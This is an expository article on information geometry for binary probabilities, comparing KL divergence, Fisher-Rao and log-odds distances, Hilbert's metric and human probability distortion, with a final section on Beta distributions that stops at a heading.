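The numbers are large because both hypotheses predict the same result on almost every run. *Bayesian posteriors for arbitrarily rare events* makes the similar point that when two events are both arbitrarily rare, it takes a large data set to have a high probability of correctly judging which is more likely.

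The reciprocal rule is useless at the endpoints. If one machine never fails and the other fails with probability ε, D(ε||0) is infinite, so its reciprocal is zero. Zero is a correct lower bound on the number of runs, but the first failure takes 1/ε runs on average.

In *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024) study this pair of chances when the inspector must decide after a fixed number of runs. They find that the number of runs needed depends on which hypothesis has the low prior probability. Suppose ε = 0.01, the improbable hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.001, and the overall error probability must be at most 0.0001.

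If "never fails" is the improbable hypothesis, the inspector needs to see 917 runs without a failure, which a machine that fails 1% of the time would almost never produce. If "fails 1% of the time" is the improbable hypothesis, the inspector can assume that the machine never fails unless a failure turns up. The only possible error is then to miss a faulty machine, and 230 runs make that rare enough. For a failure rate of ε, a prior of α on the improbable hypothesis and a permitted error of α/10, the required numbers of runs grow like ln(1/α)/ε in the first case and 1/ε in the second.

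When the two hypotheses are equally probable at the start, the number of runs follows the Hellinger divergence, 1 − √(pq) − √((1−p)(1−q)), which is symmetric and always finite. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) gives the rule for an error probability below one tenth: the number of observations is about the reciprocal of this divergence, up to a constant factor. (If the inspector needs to do only slightly better than guessing, other properties of the two distributions matter too, as *Tight Information Complexity of the Coin Problem in the Broadcast Model* (2026) notes.)

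For chances of 0 and ε, the Hellinger divergence is about ε/2, so the number of runs is correctly proportional to 1/ε. This divergence is one eighth of the squared chord between the two points on the circle of radius 2 where arc lengths are Fisher-Rao distances, so the geometry of the circle gives a usable answer for this task even at the endpoint.

### The Fisher metric as the second-order part

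To see how KL divergence produces the Fisher metric, hold p fixed and vary q. The slope of D(q||p) with respect to q is

ln(q/(1−q)) − ln(p/(1−p)),

the difference between the two log-odds. At q = p this slope is zero, so a tiny change in q produces no first-order divergence. Differentiating again gives

1/q + 1/(1−q) = 1/(q(1−q)),

which is the Fisher information of one toss. By Taylor's theorem, a small step dp from p therefore has divergence

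D(p+dp||p) ≈ ½ dp²/(p(1−p)) = ½ ds²,

where ds is the Fisher length of the step.

The other direction gives the same result. The slope of D(q||p) with respect to p is (p−q)/(p(1−p)), which is zero at p = q and increases there at the rate 1/(p(1−p)). For a step of size h, the two directions first differ in the h³ terms. When h is small enough, these are negligible beside the h² terms, so the divergence is almost symmetric.

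Many other divergences lead to the same metric. Leinster (2018), in *The Fisher Metric Will Not Be Deformed*, considers the Rényi relative entropies, a family that includes KL divergence. For a positive number a other than 1, the Rényi relative entropy of order a is

R_a(q||p) = ln(q^a p^(1−a) + (1−q)^a (1−p)^(1−a)) / (a−1),

and it tends to D(q||p) as a tends to 1. Leinster shows that its second-order part is always the Fisher metric's, multiplied by a.

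However, these divergences differ at certainty. When the certain distribution is the second argument, R_a(p||1) is finite for every order a below 1 and equals −ln p × a/(1−a). For p = 1/2, this is 0.69 at order 0.5 and 69 at order 0.99. KL divergence and the divergences of every order above 1 are infinite. The whole family has the same metric up to scale, so the Fisher metric can't determine whether a divergence is finite at certainty.

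### How an infinite divergence and a finite length coexist

The approximation of KL divergence by half the squared Fisher-Rao distance is good in the middle of the line and poor near its ends.

| From | To | Half the squared Fisher-Rao distance | KL, averaging over "from" | KL, averaging over "to" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.000200 | 0.000200 | 0.000200 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.0203 | 0.0204 | 0.0201 |
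| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.0982 | 0.144 | 0.0713 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.00940 | 0.0141 | 0.00674 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 0.00200 | infinite | 0.00100 |

The approximation is much worse for the step from 0.99 to 0.999 than for the step from 0.5 to 0.6, even though the first step has a shorter Fisher length. Close to 1, a step counts as small only if it is small compared with the remaining gap, 1−p, and going from 0.99 to 0.999 removes nine tenths of that gap.

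Half the squared Fisher length does not approximate the KL divergence for the last step, from 1−ε to 1, however small ε is. The Fisher length of this step is about 2√ε, so half its square is about 2ε. The KL divergence is about ε if the expectation is taken under the certain distribution, and infinite if it is taken under the uncertain one.

Writing all three quantities as integrals makes the difference clear. Let g(t) = 1/(t(1−t)) be the Fisher metric's coefficient at the point t. Integrating the second derivatives found above gives, for the stretch from p to 1,

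D(1||p) = ∫ (1−t) g(t) dt,

Fisher-Rao distance = ∫ √g(t) dt,

D(p||1) = ∫ (t−p) g(t) dt.

As t approaches 1, g(t) grows like 1/(1−t). In the integral for D(1||p), the factor 1−t cancels this growth and leaves ∫ dt/t = −ln p. The Fisher-Rao distance uses the square root of g(t), which grows like 1/√(1−t), so its integral is finite. In D(p||1), the factor t−p tends to 1−p, so the integrand still grows like 1/(1−t) and the integral is infinite. Near t = 1, the three integrals correspond to steps of length dt/(1−t)^k with k = 0, k = 1/2 and k = 1, respectively.

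### Detours and symmetric versions

KL divergence violates the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour can't be shorter than the direct route. Going directly from 0.5 to 0.9 gives D(0.5||0.9) = 0.511, but going through 0.7 gives D(0.5||0.7) + D(0.7||0.9) = 0.087 + 0.154 = 0.241, less than half as much.

Leinster points out that the square root of KL divergence also breaks the triangle inequality, even though KL divergence behaves like a squared distance over small steps. For the same three chances, the direct route is √0.511 = 0.715, which is longer than the detour of 0.295 + 0.392 = 0.687.

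Near certainty, KL divergence can violate the triangle inequality by any amount. The sequence 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on approaches certainty. The divergences from each member to the next, with the expectation taken under the earlier probability, are 0.144, 0.0141, 0.00140 and so on, and they add up to only 0.160. The direct divergence from 0.9 to a later member grows without limit along the sequence, and D(0.9||1) is infinite.

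Adding the two directions produces a symmetric divergence with a simple formula:

D(q||p) + D(p||q) = (q−p) × (log-odds of q − log-odds of p).

The symmetrised divergence between 0.9 and 0.99 is the difference in probability times the difference in log-odds, or 0.09 × 2.398 = 0.216. Adding the two directions removes the asymmetry, but the divergence between certainty and any other probability is still infinite, because the difference in log-odds is infinite and the difference in probability is not zero.

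The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this problem by comparing both distributions with their midpoint, m = (p+q)/2. It is the average of D(p||m) and D(q||m). The midpoint gives every outcome at least half the probability that p or q gives it, so neither term can exceed ln 2. Between an even chance and certainty the midpoint is 0.75. The two terms are then 0.144 and 0.288, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.216. (It equals the symmetrised KL divergence between 0.9 and 0.99 to three decimal places by coincidence.)

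Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it once. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average information that the result gives about which coin it was. It can't exceed one bit, because the question has only two equally likely answers. Pensia and colleagues estimate the number of observations needed by, roughly, dividing the initial uncertainty by the information from one observation, adjusted for unequal priors. For chances of 0.99 and 1 with equal priors, this is 0.693/0.00348, or about 200 tosses, up to a constant factor.

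The square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence obeys the triangle inequality, so it is a true distance, and under it certainty is a finite distance from every credence. For small steps, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is one eighth of the squared Fisher length, so the Fisher metric again describes how a divergence behaves locally.

### Skilling's objection

In *Critique of information geometry* (2014), John Skilling argues from the asymmetry of KL divergence that no distance between probability distributions, including the Fisher-Rao distance, is compatible with the structure of probability theory. He holds that the basic symmetries of probability theory allow only KL divergence as a measure of how far a destination distribution is from its source. This measure depends on which distribution is the source, whereas a distance must be the same in both directions.

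Skilling is right that KL divergence is not a distance, and no symmetric measure could give ln 2 in one direction and infinity in the other. Caticha agrees that its asymmetry prevents it from being a distance, but derives the Fisher metric only from the divergence between infinitesimally close distributions. The second-order part of that divergence is symmetric, as the calculation above shows for a binary event. Skilling's conclusion would follow only if a compatible distance also had to match KL divergence between distant points, which Caticha doesn't claim.

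Skilling's *Information Geometry Conflicts With Independence* (2019) bases the objection on independent systems. If two coins are independent, the divergence for the pair should be the sum of the divergences for each coin, as it is with KL divergence. Skilling argues that KL divergence is the only connection between distributions that preserves independence, and that any geometry must therefore introduce interference between separate systems.

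Additivity alone does not support such a strong conclusion. Every Rényi relative entropy is also additive for independent systems, and the one of order 1/2 is symmetric and a function of the Fisher-Rao distance d, given by R_½ = −2 ln cos(d/2). Between an even chance and certainty, d = π/2 and R_½ = ln 2. For two independent coins that each go from an even chance to certainty, R_½ = 2 ln 2. A quantity calculated from the Fisher-Rao distance can therefore be additive for independent systems.

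Skilling also relies on a stronger requirement. When an agent chooses a new distribution that satisfies certain constraints and distorts the old one as little as possible, the choice for one system should not depend on the choice for an unrelated system. Skilling argues that only KL divergence guarantees this. That is a reason to use KL divergence when choosing a new distribution, but the Fisher-Rao distance still measures how easily repeated trials distinguish two chances.

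The 2019 paper adds a counter-example, a family of distributions on a circle with a location v and a width w, both between 0 and 1. If v is fixed, the Fisher metric's coefficient for w is C/(w(1−w)), where C is a constant. This is the Bernoulli line's metric apart from scale, and the total length is π√C. If v can vary too, the space is two-dimensional, with area proportional to the integral of 1/(w(1−w)), which is infinite. Anyone who treated equal areas as equally probable would therefore believe different things about the width depending on whether they knew the location, although the location should have no bearing on the width in this model.

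This is a serious problem for a rule that derives prior probabilities from areas or volumes. Caticha's defence of the metric does not depend on such a rule. Caticha argues that geometry determines which distribution is uniform, but leaves open whether a uniform distribution represents ignorance or any rational agent's beliefs. The counter-example also does not affect lengths, since a path from w = 1/2 to w = 1 with v fixed has length π√C/2 whether or not the model allows v to vary. The area is infinite because the length of a full circuit of the possible locations grows without limit as w approaches 0 or 1.

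Critchley, Marriott and Salmon respond to the asymmetry differently, by changing the geometry. They build it around one distribution, a "preferred point", which could be the true distribution. They argue that in such a geometry it is natural for a divergence to be asymmetric and to break the triangle inequality. This suits a comparison between a true chance and a mistaken belief about it, because the two distributions have different roles.

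Skilling accepts that information geometry is consistent mathematics and may have specialised uses. The objection is strongest near certainty, where the local agreement between KL divergence and the Fisher metric fails. If a coin's chance of heads is 0.999 and an agent is certain it will land heads, the agent's belief is only 0.063 from the truth in Fisher-Rao distance. But D(0.999||1) is infinite, because the agent gives probability zero to tails, which can occur.

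## Log-odds distance and the evidence needed to reach certainty

The log-odds distance between two credences measures how much evidence it takes to move an agent from one to the other. This distance is infinite between a credence of 1/2 and certainty. An observation with a finite likelihood ratio changes the log-odds by a finite amount, so no finite number of such observations can take an uncertain agent to a credence of 1.

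### Bayes' rule as addition

Suppose an agent has credence P(H) in a hypothesis H and then observes evidence E. By Bayes' theorem, the new credences in H and in its negation are

P(H|E) = P(H) P(E|H)/P(E) and P(not-H|E) = P(not-H) P(E|not-H)/P(E).

Dividing one by the other cancels P(E):

P(H|E)/P(not-H|E) = P(H)/P(not-H) × P(E|H)/P(E|not-H).

The posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

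posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + log likelihood ratio.

The size of the step depends on the evidence, not on the starting credence. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a screening test for HIV among Chinese blood donors, about 1 in 100,000 of whom had the virus. The test came back positive for 99.7% of donors with the virus and 0.2% of those without it, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of about 500 and adds 6.2 to the log-odds. It raises a randomly chosen donor's log-odds of having the virus from −11.5 to −5.3, which is a credence of about 0.5%. For someone with even odds before the test, the same step raises the credence from 50% to 99.8%.

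### Weight of evidence

*J. B. S. Haldane’s Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* traces the likelihood ratio, as a measure of the strength of evidence, to Johann Lambert in 1760 and Daniel Bernoulli in 1777.

According to the same history, published in 2015, the philosopher C. S. Peirce was calling it a measure of "weight of evidence" by 1878, the year he published *The Probability of Induction*.

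Alan Turing arrived at the idea during the Second World War without knowing of Peirce's work. In *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015), a wartime paper that became public decades later, Turing defines a deciban as the evidence that multiplies the odds by 10^(1/10), or about 1.26. The paper's example is a man whose prior odds of having died of heart failure are 1 to 4.

| Observation | Probability if heart failure | Probability otherwise | Likelihood ratio | Decibans |
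|---|---|---|---|---|
| He died in bed | 2/3 | 1/4 | 2.67 | 4.3 |
| His father died of heart failure | 2/5 | 1/6 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| His bedroom was on the ground floor | 1/2 | 1/20 | 10 | 10 |

The evidence comes to 18.1 decibans and the prior odds to −6, which leaves the theory "12.1 deciban up on evens", or odds of about 16:1. Adding the scores is valid only if the observations are independent both among men who died of heart failure and among men who did not.

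The statistician I. J. Good worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking and later developed the subject under Peirce's name for it, "weight of evidence". In *Weight of Evidence*, he considers the topic almost as important as probability itself and warns that evidence and information are related but different. An agent who moves from even credence to certainty gains only one bit of information by the usual measure, but needs infinite evidence to justify the move.

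The physicist E. T. Jaynes measured evidence in decibels, which are the same size as Turing's decibans. Yudkowsky recounts that Jaynes tried natural logarithms after pocket calculators made them easy to compute, but found decimal ones easier to grasp. A credence of 0.9999 is 40 decibels above even odds, and each additional 9 in the credence adds 10 decibels.

### Two coins

Suppose a coin's chance of heads is either 0.6 or 0.4, and an agent starts with even odds. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, which adds ln 1.5 = 0.405 to the log-odds. Each tail subtracts the same amount. Only the lead of heads over tails matters, so 60 heads and 40 tails give the same odds as 20 heads in a row, about 3,325:1.

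If the chance really is 0.6, the average change per toss is

0.6 × 0.405 − 0.4 × 0.405 = 0.081 nats,

which is the KL divergence D(0.6||0.4). A credence of 0.9999 has log-odds of 9.21, so reaching it takes about 9.21/0.081 = 114 tosses on average. (The exact average is 115, because the lead must be a whole number of heads and 22 are too few.) Individual runs vary a great deal, with a standard deviation of about 53 tosses.

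Each further nine in the probability adds about ln 10 = 2.30 to the log-odds and takes about 28 more tosses. The table compares several steps towards certainty, with the average number of tosses calculated by the same division.

| From | To | Fisher-Rao distance | Log-odds distance | Average tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.201 | 0.405 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.927 | 2.197 | 27 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.443 | 2.398 | 30 |
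| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.137 | 2.312 | 29 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 0.063 | infinite | no finite number |

After n tosses, the log-odds have risen by at most 0.405n. This is finite for every n, so the credence is still below 1, although it tends to 1 as the tosses continue. An observation could have an infinite likelihood ratio only if one of the hypotheses ruled it out, and both of these coins can land either way.

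The Fisher-Rao distance covered by a toss depends on the agent's credence at the time. A head that moves an agent from 0.5 to 0.6 covers a distance of 0.201, but at a credence of 0.9999 it moves the agent to about 0.99993, a distance of only 0.0037. The steps shrink quickly enough that infinitely many heads cover a finite distance.

### The distance that every update preserves

Suppose two agents have different credences in H, see the same evidence and agree on its likelihood ratio r. Each multiplies their odds by r, so the ratio of their odds doesn't change. We might therefore require the distance between their credences to stay the same after such an update.

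Log-odds distance meets this requirement because both agents' log-odds change by ln r. It is the only distance defined by path length that meets it, up to a constant factor.

To prove this, let h(θ) dθ be the length of a small step dθ in log-odds, where h is positive and continuous. An update with likelihood ratio r adds c = ln r to the log-odds of every credence. If the update preserves lengths, the interval from a to b is as long as the one from a + c to b + c. Letting b approach a gives h(a) = h(a + c). Since r can be any positive number, c can be any real number, so h is constant. The distance between two credences is then that constant times the difference in their log-odds.

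In terms of probability, dθ = dp/(p(1−p)), so the squared step length is

ds² = dp²/(p²(1−p)²).

The coefficient is the square of the Fisher metric's coefficient. The length from p = 1/2 to p = 1 − ε is

∫ dp/(p(1−p)) = ln((1−ε)/ε),

which grows without limit as ε shrinks to 0.

The proof of uniqueness uses every possible likelihood ratio, but a much weaker requirement is enough to make certainty infinitely far away. If the distance between two agents only has to stay the same when both see a head in the two-coin example, the function h can vary, as long as it repeats every 0.405 along the log-odds line. Each head still moves an agent the same distance as the one before, and getting from an even credence to certainty would take infinitely many heads.

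The restriction to path lengths matters more, because the infinite distance to certainty depends on the assumption that successive pieces of evidence add up. Suppose we instead define the distance between two credences as their difference in log-odds or 1, whichever is smaller. Every update preserves this distance and it obeys the triangle inequality, yet no two credences are more than 1 apart. But it measures evidence poorly, because ten observations, each with a log likelihood ratio of 1, would count for no more than one.

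The agents also need to agree on the likelihood ratio. They will if H and its alternative each fix the probability of the evidence, as with the two coins. But suppose the alternative to a chance of 0.6 is that the chance is either 0.4 or 0.5. An agent who thinks 0.4 is much more likely than 0.5 gives a head a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, while one who thinks the opposite gives it about 1.2. A head then raises the first agent's log-odds by about 0.41 and the second's by about 0.18, which changes the distance between them. Log-odds distance is therefore best suited to disagreements about H between people who agree on what H and its negation predict.

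### Comparison with Chentsov's condition

The condition on updates requires lengths to stay the same when an agent learns something, which multiplies p and 1−p by different numbers and then rescales them to add up to 1. Chentsov's condition, which leads to the Fisher metric, requires lengths to stay the same when someone adds irrelevant detail to the record of an experiment.

The Fisher metric fails the condition that updating on the same evidence should leave the distance between two agents' credences unchanged. If two agents have credences of 0.9 and 0.99 and both see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100, their credences become 0.9989 and 0.9999. The Fisher-Rao distance between them falls from 0.443 to 0.047, although the second agent's odds are still eleven times the first's.

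This is not a defect when the points on the line are chances, since looking at a coin does not change its bias. When the points are credences, it is a good reason to prefer log-odds distance as a measure of evidence. Chentsov's condition does not count against that choice, since splitting outcomes also preserves log-odds distance.

### Hilbert's metric

Log-odds distance is the two-outcome case of a metric named after the mathematician David Hilbert, which applies inside any bounded convex region. To find the distance between two points M and M′, extend the line through them until it meets the edge of the region, at A on M's side and at A′ on the side of M′. The distance is

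ln( (|A′M| × |AM′|) / (|A′M′| × |AM|) ),

where |AM| is the ordinary distance from A to M.

For a binary event, the region is the segment from 0 to 1. If M is at p and M′ is at a larger probability q, the formula gives ln((1−p)q/((1−q)p)), which Nielsen and Sun identify as the difference in log-odds. The denominator contains 1−q, the gap between M′ and the edge, so the distance grows without bound as q approaches 1.

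With more than two outcomes, the Hilbert distance between two agents is the largest difference in their log-odds for one outcome against another, over all pairs of outcomes. Suppose one agent gives three hypotheses credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The agents differ most over the first hypothesis against the third, where their odds are 2.5 and 0.4, so the distance is ln(2.5/0.4) = 1.83.

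Bayesian updates preserve this distance for any number of hypotheses. Evidence multiplies both agents' odds for each pair of hypotheses by the same likelihood ratio, which cancels when we compare one agent's odds with the other's. If the evidence has probabilities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 under the three hypotheses, one agent's credences become 0.71, 0.21 and 0.07, and the other's become 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26. The distance between them is still 1.83.

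The same formula explains why merging outcomes cannot increase the distance. The formula is equivalent to dividing one agent's probability for each outcome by the other's, then subtracting the logarithm of the smallest ratio from the logarithm of the largest. The ratio for a merged outcome lies between the two original ratios, so merging can't widen the range. If the agents in the example merge the second and third hypotheses, the distance falls from 1.83 to 1.39.

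Noise in a record shrinks the distance too. Nielsen and Sun cite a theorem, which Garrett Birkhoff and Hans Samelson proved independently in 1957, that limits how much of the distance remains. If a witness misreports one toss in ten, the reports preserve at most 80% of any finite log-odds distance between two coins. The distance between a fair coin and one that always lands heads is infinite, and the witness's reports reduce it to 2.20.

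Chentsov's theorem applies only to Riemannian metrics, and Hilbert's metric is not Riemannian when there are three or more outcomes. With three outcomes, the points within a small distance of a given point form a hexagon, because each of the six ordered pairs of outcomes determines one straight side.

No family of Riemannian metrics can be invariant under both updating and splitting. If every update preserves a Riemannian metric, then by the argument above its coefficients are constant in the coordinates given by the log-odds between outcomes, which puts the edges at infinity. If splitting preserves the whole family, then by Chentsov's theorem it is the Fisher metric, whose edges are at a finite distance. Having both kinds of invariance therefore requires giving up the quadratic rule for small steps. Hilbert's metric does this, and it puts certainty infinitely far away.

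### One measure for evidence and another for decisions

In the forum post *Probability space has 2 metrics*, Hobson argues for comparing credences by log-odds distance when updating on evidence, and by the plain difference in probability when calculating expected utility. If an action raises the probability of an outcome worth u from p to q, it adds u(q−p) to expected utility, so going from 0 to 0.01 is worth as much as going from 0.46 to 0.47.

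Hobson imagines an imperfect agent that uses a single metric for both purposes, stretching the ends of the line more than probability does but less than log-odds does. This agent would give too much weight to small differences in probability near 0 and 1 when making decisions, and would change extreme credences too much on weak evidence when updating. Both errors resemble known human biases, and Hobson suggests that people might use such a metric.

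The Fisher metric is of this intermediate kind, so we can use it to see how large the errors would be. Going from a probability of 0 to 0.01 covers a Fisher-Rao distance of 0.200, ten times the distance from 0.46 to 0.47. A likelihood ratio of ten can move the odds from 10,000:1 against a hypothesis to 1,000:1 against, which covers a distance of 0.043, or from 10:1 against to even odds, which covers 0.958.

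An agent that used Fisher-Rao distance to measure evidence would also become certain too soon. An observation with a likelihood ratio of 2 moves an even credence to 0.667, a distance of 0.340. If the agent moved that far after every such observation, it would reach certainty on the fifth, because certainty is 1.571 from an even credence. After the same five observations, a Bayesian agent would have odds of 32:1 and a credence of 0.97.

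One reader of Hobson's post objected that going from no chance to a 0.01% chance may mean starting to keep track of a possibility. The reader also suggested that people may ignore the difference between one in a million and one in a trillion, both when updating their beliefs and when making decisions. Ignoring it in decisions would be the opposite of the error Hobson predicts.

### How people represent probabilities

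Experiments support part of Hobson's proposal. Zhang, Ren and Maloney (2020), in *The bounded rationality of probability distortion*, build on an earlier analysis in which Zhang and Maloney fitted one formula to 20 datasets from 12 studies of probability, relative frequency and confidence. If p is the true probability and π is the one that a person reports or acts on, the formula is

log-odds of π = γ × (log-odds of p) + (1−γ) × (log-odds of p₀).

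The slope γ measures how strongly the person's log-odds respond to the true log-odds, and p₀ is the probability at which there is no distortion. With γ = 1/2 and p₀ = 1/2, a person treats 0.01 as about 0.09 and 0.99 as about 0.91. People commonly overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones in this way.

A slope γ between 0 and 1 gives decisions the kind of intermediate metric that Hobson describes. Near certainty, a small change dp changes π in proportion to dp/(1−p)^(1−γ). For γ = 1/2, this change grows at the same rate as the Fisher length of dp as p approaches 1. The total change in π is finite, because π reaches 1 when p does.

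Zhang and colleagues caution that the formula describes a regularity without explaining it. To explain it, they propose that people convert a probability to log-odds, cut it off at an upper and a lower bound, and store the result on a noisy internal scale of limited length. In their model, people then compensate for the noise by pulling the stored value towards an anchor, more strongly when they are less sure of that value.

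To test this model, the researchers gave 75 people two tasks that used the same 11 probabilities, from 0.01 to 0.99. In the first, participants chose between sure amounts of money and gambles with two possible payoffs. From these choices, the researchers inferred how much each of 165 gambles was worth to each participant. In the second, participants estimated the percentage of black or white dots in displays of 200 to 600 dots. The researchers also reanalysed gambling data from 10 people in an earlier study. Of the 12 models they compared, the bounded log-odds model had the best overall fit in both tasks.

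The fitted bounds were narrow, at about 0.16 and 0.80 for the dots and 0.35 and 0.85 for the gambles. In the gambling task, the model therefore maps 0.9, 0.99 and 1 to the same value before it compensates for noise. It also implies a jump at certainty, since people treat a probability of 1 as if it were lower. Zhang and colleagues point to similar results from Yang and Shadlen's study of two monkeys. The monkeys responded to evidence roughly in proportion to its log-odds, but conclusive evidence, which has infinite log-odds, had only a bounded effect. For one monkey, the bounds were equivalent to probabilities of 0.15 and 0.81.

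Narrow bounds can make efficient use of a limited scale, because a wider range would leave less room to distinguish the values within it. A typical participant's fitted bounds came within 3% of the maximum information the scale could carry about the true probabilities. Covering the full range from 0.01 to 0.99 would have lost 17% of that maximum for the dots and 12% for the gambles.

These results are harder to reconcile with one fixed metric for every purpose. The bounds differed between tasks, and a participant's slope in one task did not predict their slope in the other. About 10% of participants showed the opposite distortion, underestimating small probabilities and overestimating large ones. *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty* also describes a few such people among 22 participants who judged relative frequencies in a changing display.

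Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function*. In their model, the brain encodes a probability p as a signal F(p) plus random noise of standard deviation σ, and the person makes the best estimate of p from that signal and prior expectations. The Fisher information of the signal is F′(p)²/σ², so a small step dp has length F′(p) dp/σ. If F is the log-odds, this length is the log-odds distance divided by σ, and certainty is infinitely far from every other probability.

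That would require unlimited precision at 0 and 1, which Tong and colleagues consider biologically implausible. They therefore also use

F(p) = ln((p+β)/(1−p+β)),

where β is a small positive number. The distance to certainty is then finite. With β = 0.01, F rises by 4.62 between p = 1/2 and p = 1, about as much as ordinary log-odds rise between 0.5 and 0.99.

In this model, estimates can also be distorted even when the reasoner uses the right metric. If the signal encodes log-odds, the noise is small and all probabilities are equally likely beforehand, the average error of the best estimate is approximately 2σ²p(1−p)(1−2p). This error is positive below one half and negative above it, so even an ideal reasoner with a noisy signal would overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones.

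Tong and colleagues fitted several versions of their model to dot judgements from 86 people, and all predicted held-out data better than the bounded log-odds model. The best version encoded probabilities most precisely near 0 and 1, and a version with uniform precision failed to reproduce the pattern of errors. Their model also did better than bounded log-odds on the gambling data from the 75 participants, but there uniform precision fitted almost as well. A larger set of 187,150 choices by 153 people clearly favoured greater precision near 0 and 1. That greater precision does not establish log-odds as the internal scale, because a given change in probability also covers more distance near 0 and 1 under the Fisher metric.

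They also ran a new experiment with 26 people, in which the proportions of dots clustered around two values, one below 0.5 and one above. Participants' estimates shifted towards both values. The bounded log-odds model has only one anchor, so it can't explain this, but the Bayesian model can learn a prior with two peaks.

These tasks measure how people judge or use a probability in front of them. They do not test Hobson's prediction about updating, because they do not measure how far people's log-odds move after new evidence. The discussion of Hobson's post includes a suitable experiment. A pack contains some cards that are blue on both sides and others that are blue on one side and red on the other. Someone draws a card and sees one side, which is blue. Seeing blue has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of the card being blue on both sides, so the log-odds of that should rise by 0.69 whatever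 the mix of cards in the pack.

If 1% of the cards are blue on both sides, seeing the blue side should raise the credence from 0.01 to about 0.02. An agent that moved the same Fisher-Rao distance as it would with an evenly mixed pack would go to 0.07. Bounded log-odds could make the change too small. With the bounds from the gambling task, 0.01 and 0.02 are both stored as 0.35, so the person's bets might hardly change.

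## Beliefs about an unknown chance

A single point on the Bernoulli line cannot represent the whole belief of an agent who is unsure of a coin's chance of heads. A Beta distribution is the most common representation. Under the Fisher metric on Beta distributions, certainty about the chance and certainty about the next toss are both infinitely far away.

### The Beta family

A Beta distribution has two positive parameters, α and β, and its density at chance p is proportional to

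p^(α−1) (1−p)^(β−1).

Beta(1, 1) is the uniform distribution. If α = β, the density is symmetric about one half, and it becomes narrower as both parameters grow.

An agent with a Beta(α, β) distribution over the chance p of heads can update by counting. By Bayes' theorem, a head multiplies the density by p, which adds 1 to α, and a tail multiplies it by 1−p, which adds 1 to β. The agent's credence in heads on the next toss is the mean of p, which is α/(α+β).

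Suppose two agents both start with Beta(1, 1). The first sees a head and a tail and moves to Beta(2, 2). The second sees 1,000 heads and 1,000 tails and moves to Beta(1001, 1001). Both have credence 0.5 in heads on the next toss, so they occupy the same point on the Bernoulli line. But the standard deviation of p is 0.22 for the first agent and 0.011 for the second. If each then sees ten heads in a row, the first agent's credence in heads rises to 12/14 = 0.857, while the second's rises only to 1,011/2,012 = 0.502.

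The agent who saw 2,000 tosses is nearly certain about the chance but as uncertain as possible about the next toss. Being certain about the chance makes an agent certain about the next toss only if the chance is 0 or 1.

### The Fisher metric on the family

We define a Fisher metric here by treating p as the observation and α and β as the unknowns. If a mint makes coins whose chances of heads vary according to a Beta(α, β) distribution, the Fisher information measures how much one randomly chosen coin's chance of heads reveals about α and β.

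The logarithm of the density is

(α−1) ln p + (β−1) ln(1−p) − φ(α, β), where φ(α, β) = ln Γ(α) + ln Γ(β) − ln Γ(α+β).

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to all positive numbers. The second derivatives of φ give the Fisher information, and from them Le Brigant, Preston and Puechmorel (2020), in *Fisher-Rao geometry of Dirichlet distributions*, obtain the metric

ds² = ψ′(α) dα² + ψ′(β) dβ² − ψ′(α+β) (dα+dβ)².

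Here ψ′ is the trigamma function, the second derivative of ln Γ. ψ′(x) equals 1/x² + 1/(x+1)² + 1/(x+2)² + …, which is close to 1/x² when x is small and to 1/x + 1/(2x²) when x is large.

If α and β are both equal to t, the metric becomes

ds² = 2(ψ′(t) − 2ψ′(2t)) dt².

For large t, the terms in 1/t cancel and leave dt²/(2t²), so a small step has length dt/(√2 t). Doubling t then covers a distance of ln 2/√2, or about 0.49, however large t is.

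| From | To | Standard deviation of p | Fisher-Rao distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | Beta(2, 2) | 0.289 to 0.224 | 0.564 |
| Beta(2, 2) | Beta(4, 4) | 0.224 to 0.167 | 0.531 |
| Beta(10, 10) | Beta(20, 20) | 0.109 to 0.078 | 0.499 |
| Beta(1000, 1000) | Beta(2000, 2000) | 0.0112 to 0.0079 | 0.490 |

Each doubling of the sample would move an agent about the same distance, so no finite number of doublings would bring the agent to certainty that the chance is one half. The two agents with credence 0.5 are 4.48 apart, which is more than the length of the entire Bernoulli line, π.

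### Certainty about the next toss

An agent who sees only heads keeps β fixed while α grows. With β = 1, the squared length of a small step is (ψ′(α) − ψ′(α+1)) dα², which equals dα²/α². After n heads in a row, an agent who started with Beta(1, 1) has Beta(n+1, 1), and the path between them has length ln(n+1). The agent's odds on another head are n+1 to 1, so the path length equals the log-odds. After 999 heads, the credence in another head is 0.999 and the length is 6.91.

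For other values of β, the length of a step tends to √β dα/α as α grows. This is √β times the change in log-odds, so the path is still infinitely long.

One infinitely long path to certainty does not prove that certainty is infinitely far away, because another path might be shorter. The path from Beta(1, 1) to Beta(1000, 1) with β fixed has length 6.91, but an indirect path that lowers β to 0.3 at the start and restores it to 1 at the end has length of only about 6.55. We therefore need to show that every path to certainty is infinitely long.

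Le Brigant and colleagues prove that the family of beta distributions is complete. They represent it as a surface in a flat three-dimensional space where, as in special relativity, one of the three squared coordinate differences is subtracted instead of added when computing squared distance. They show that the bending of the surface is bounded, and completeness follows from a known theorem about such surfaces. In a complete family, any path that leaves every closed and bounded region has infinite length. A path along which an agent's credence in heads tends to 1 does this, because the ratio α/β grows without limit. So does any path along which the standard deviation of p tends to zero.

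### Negative curvature

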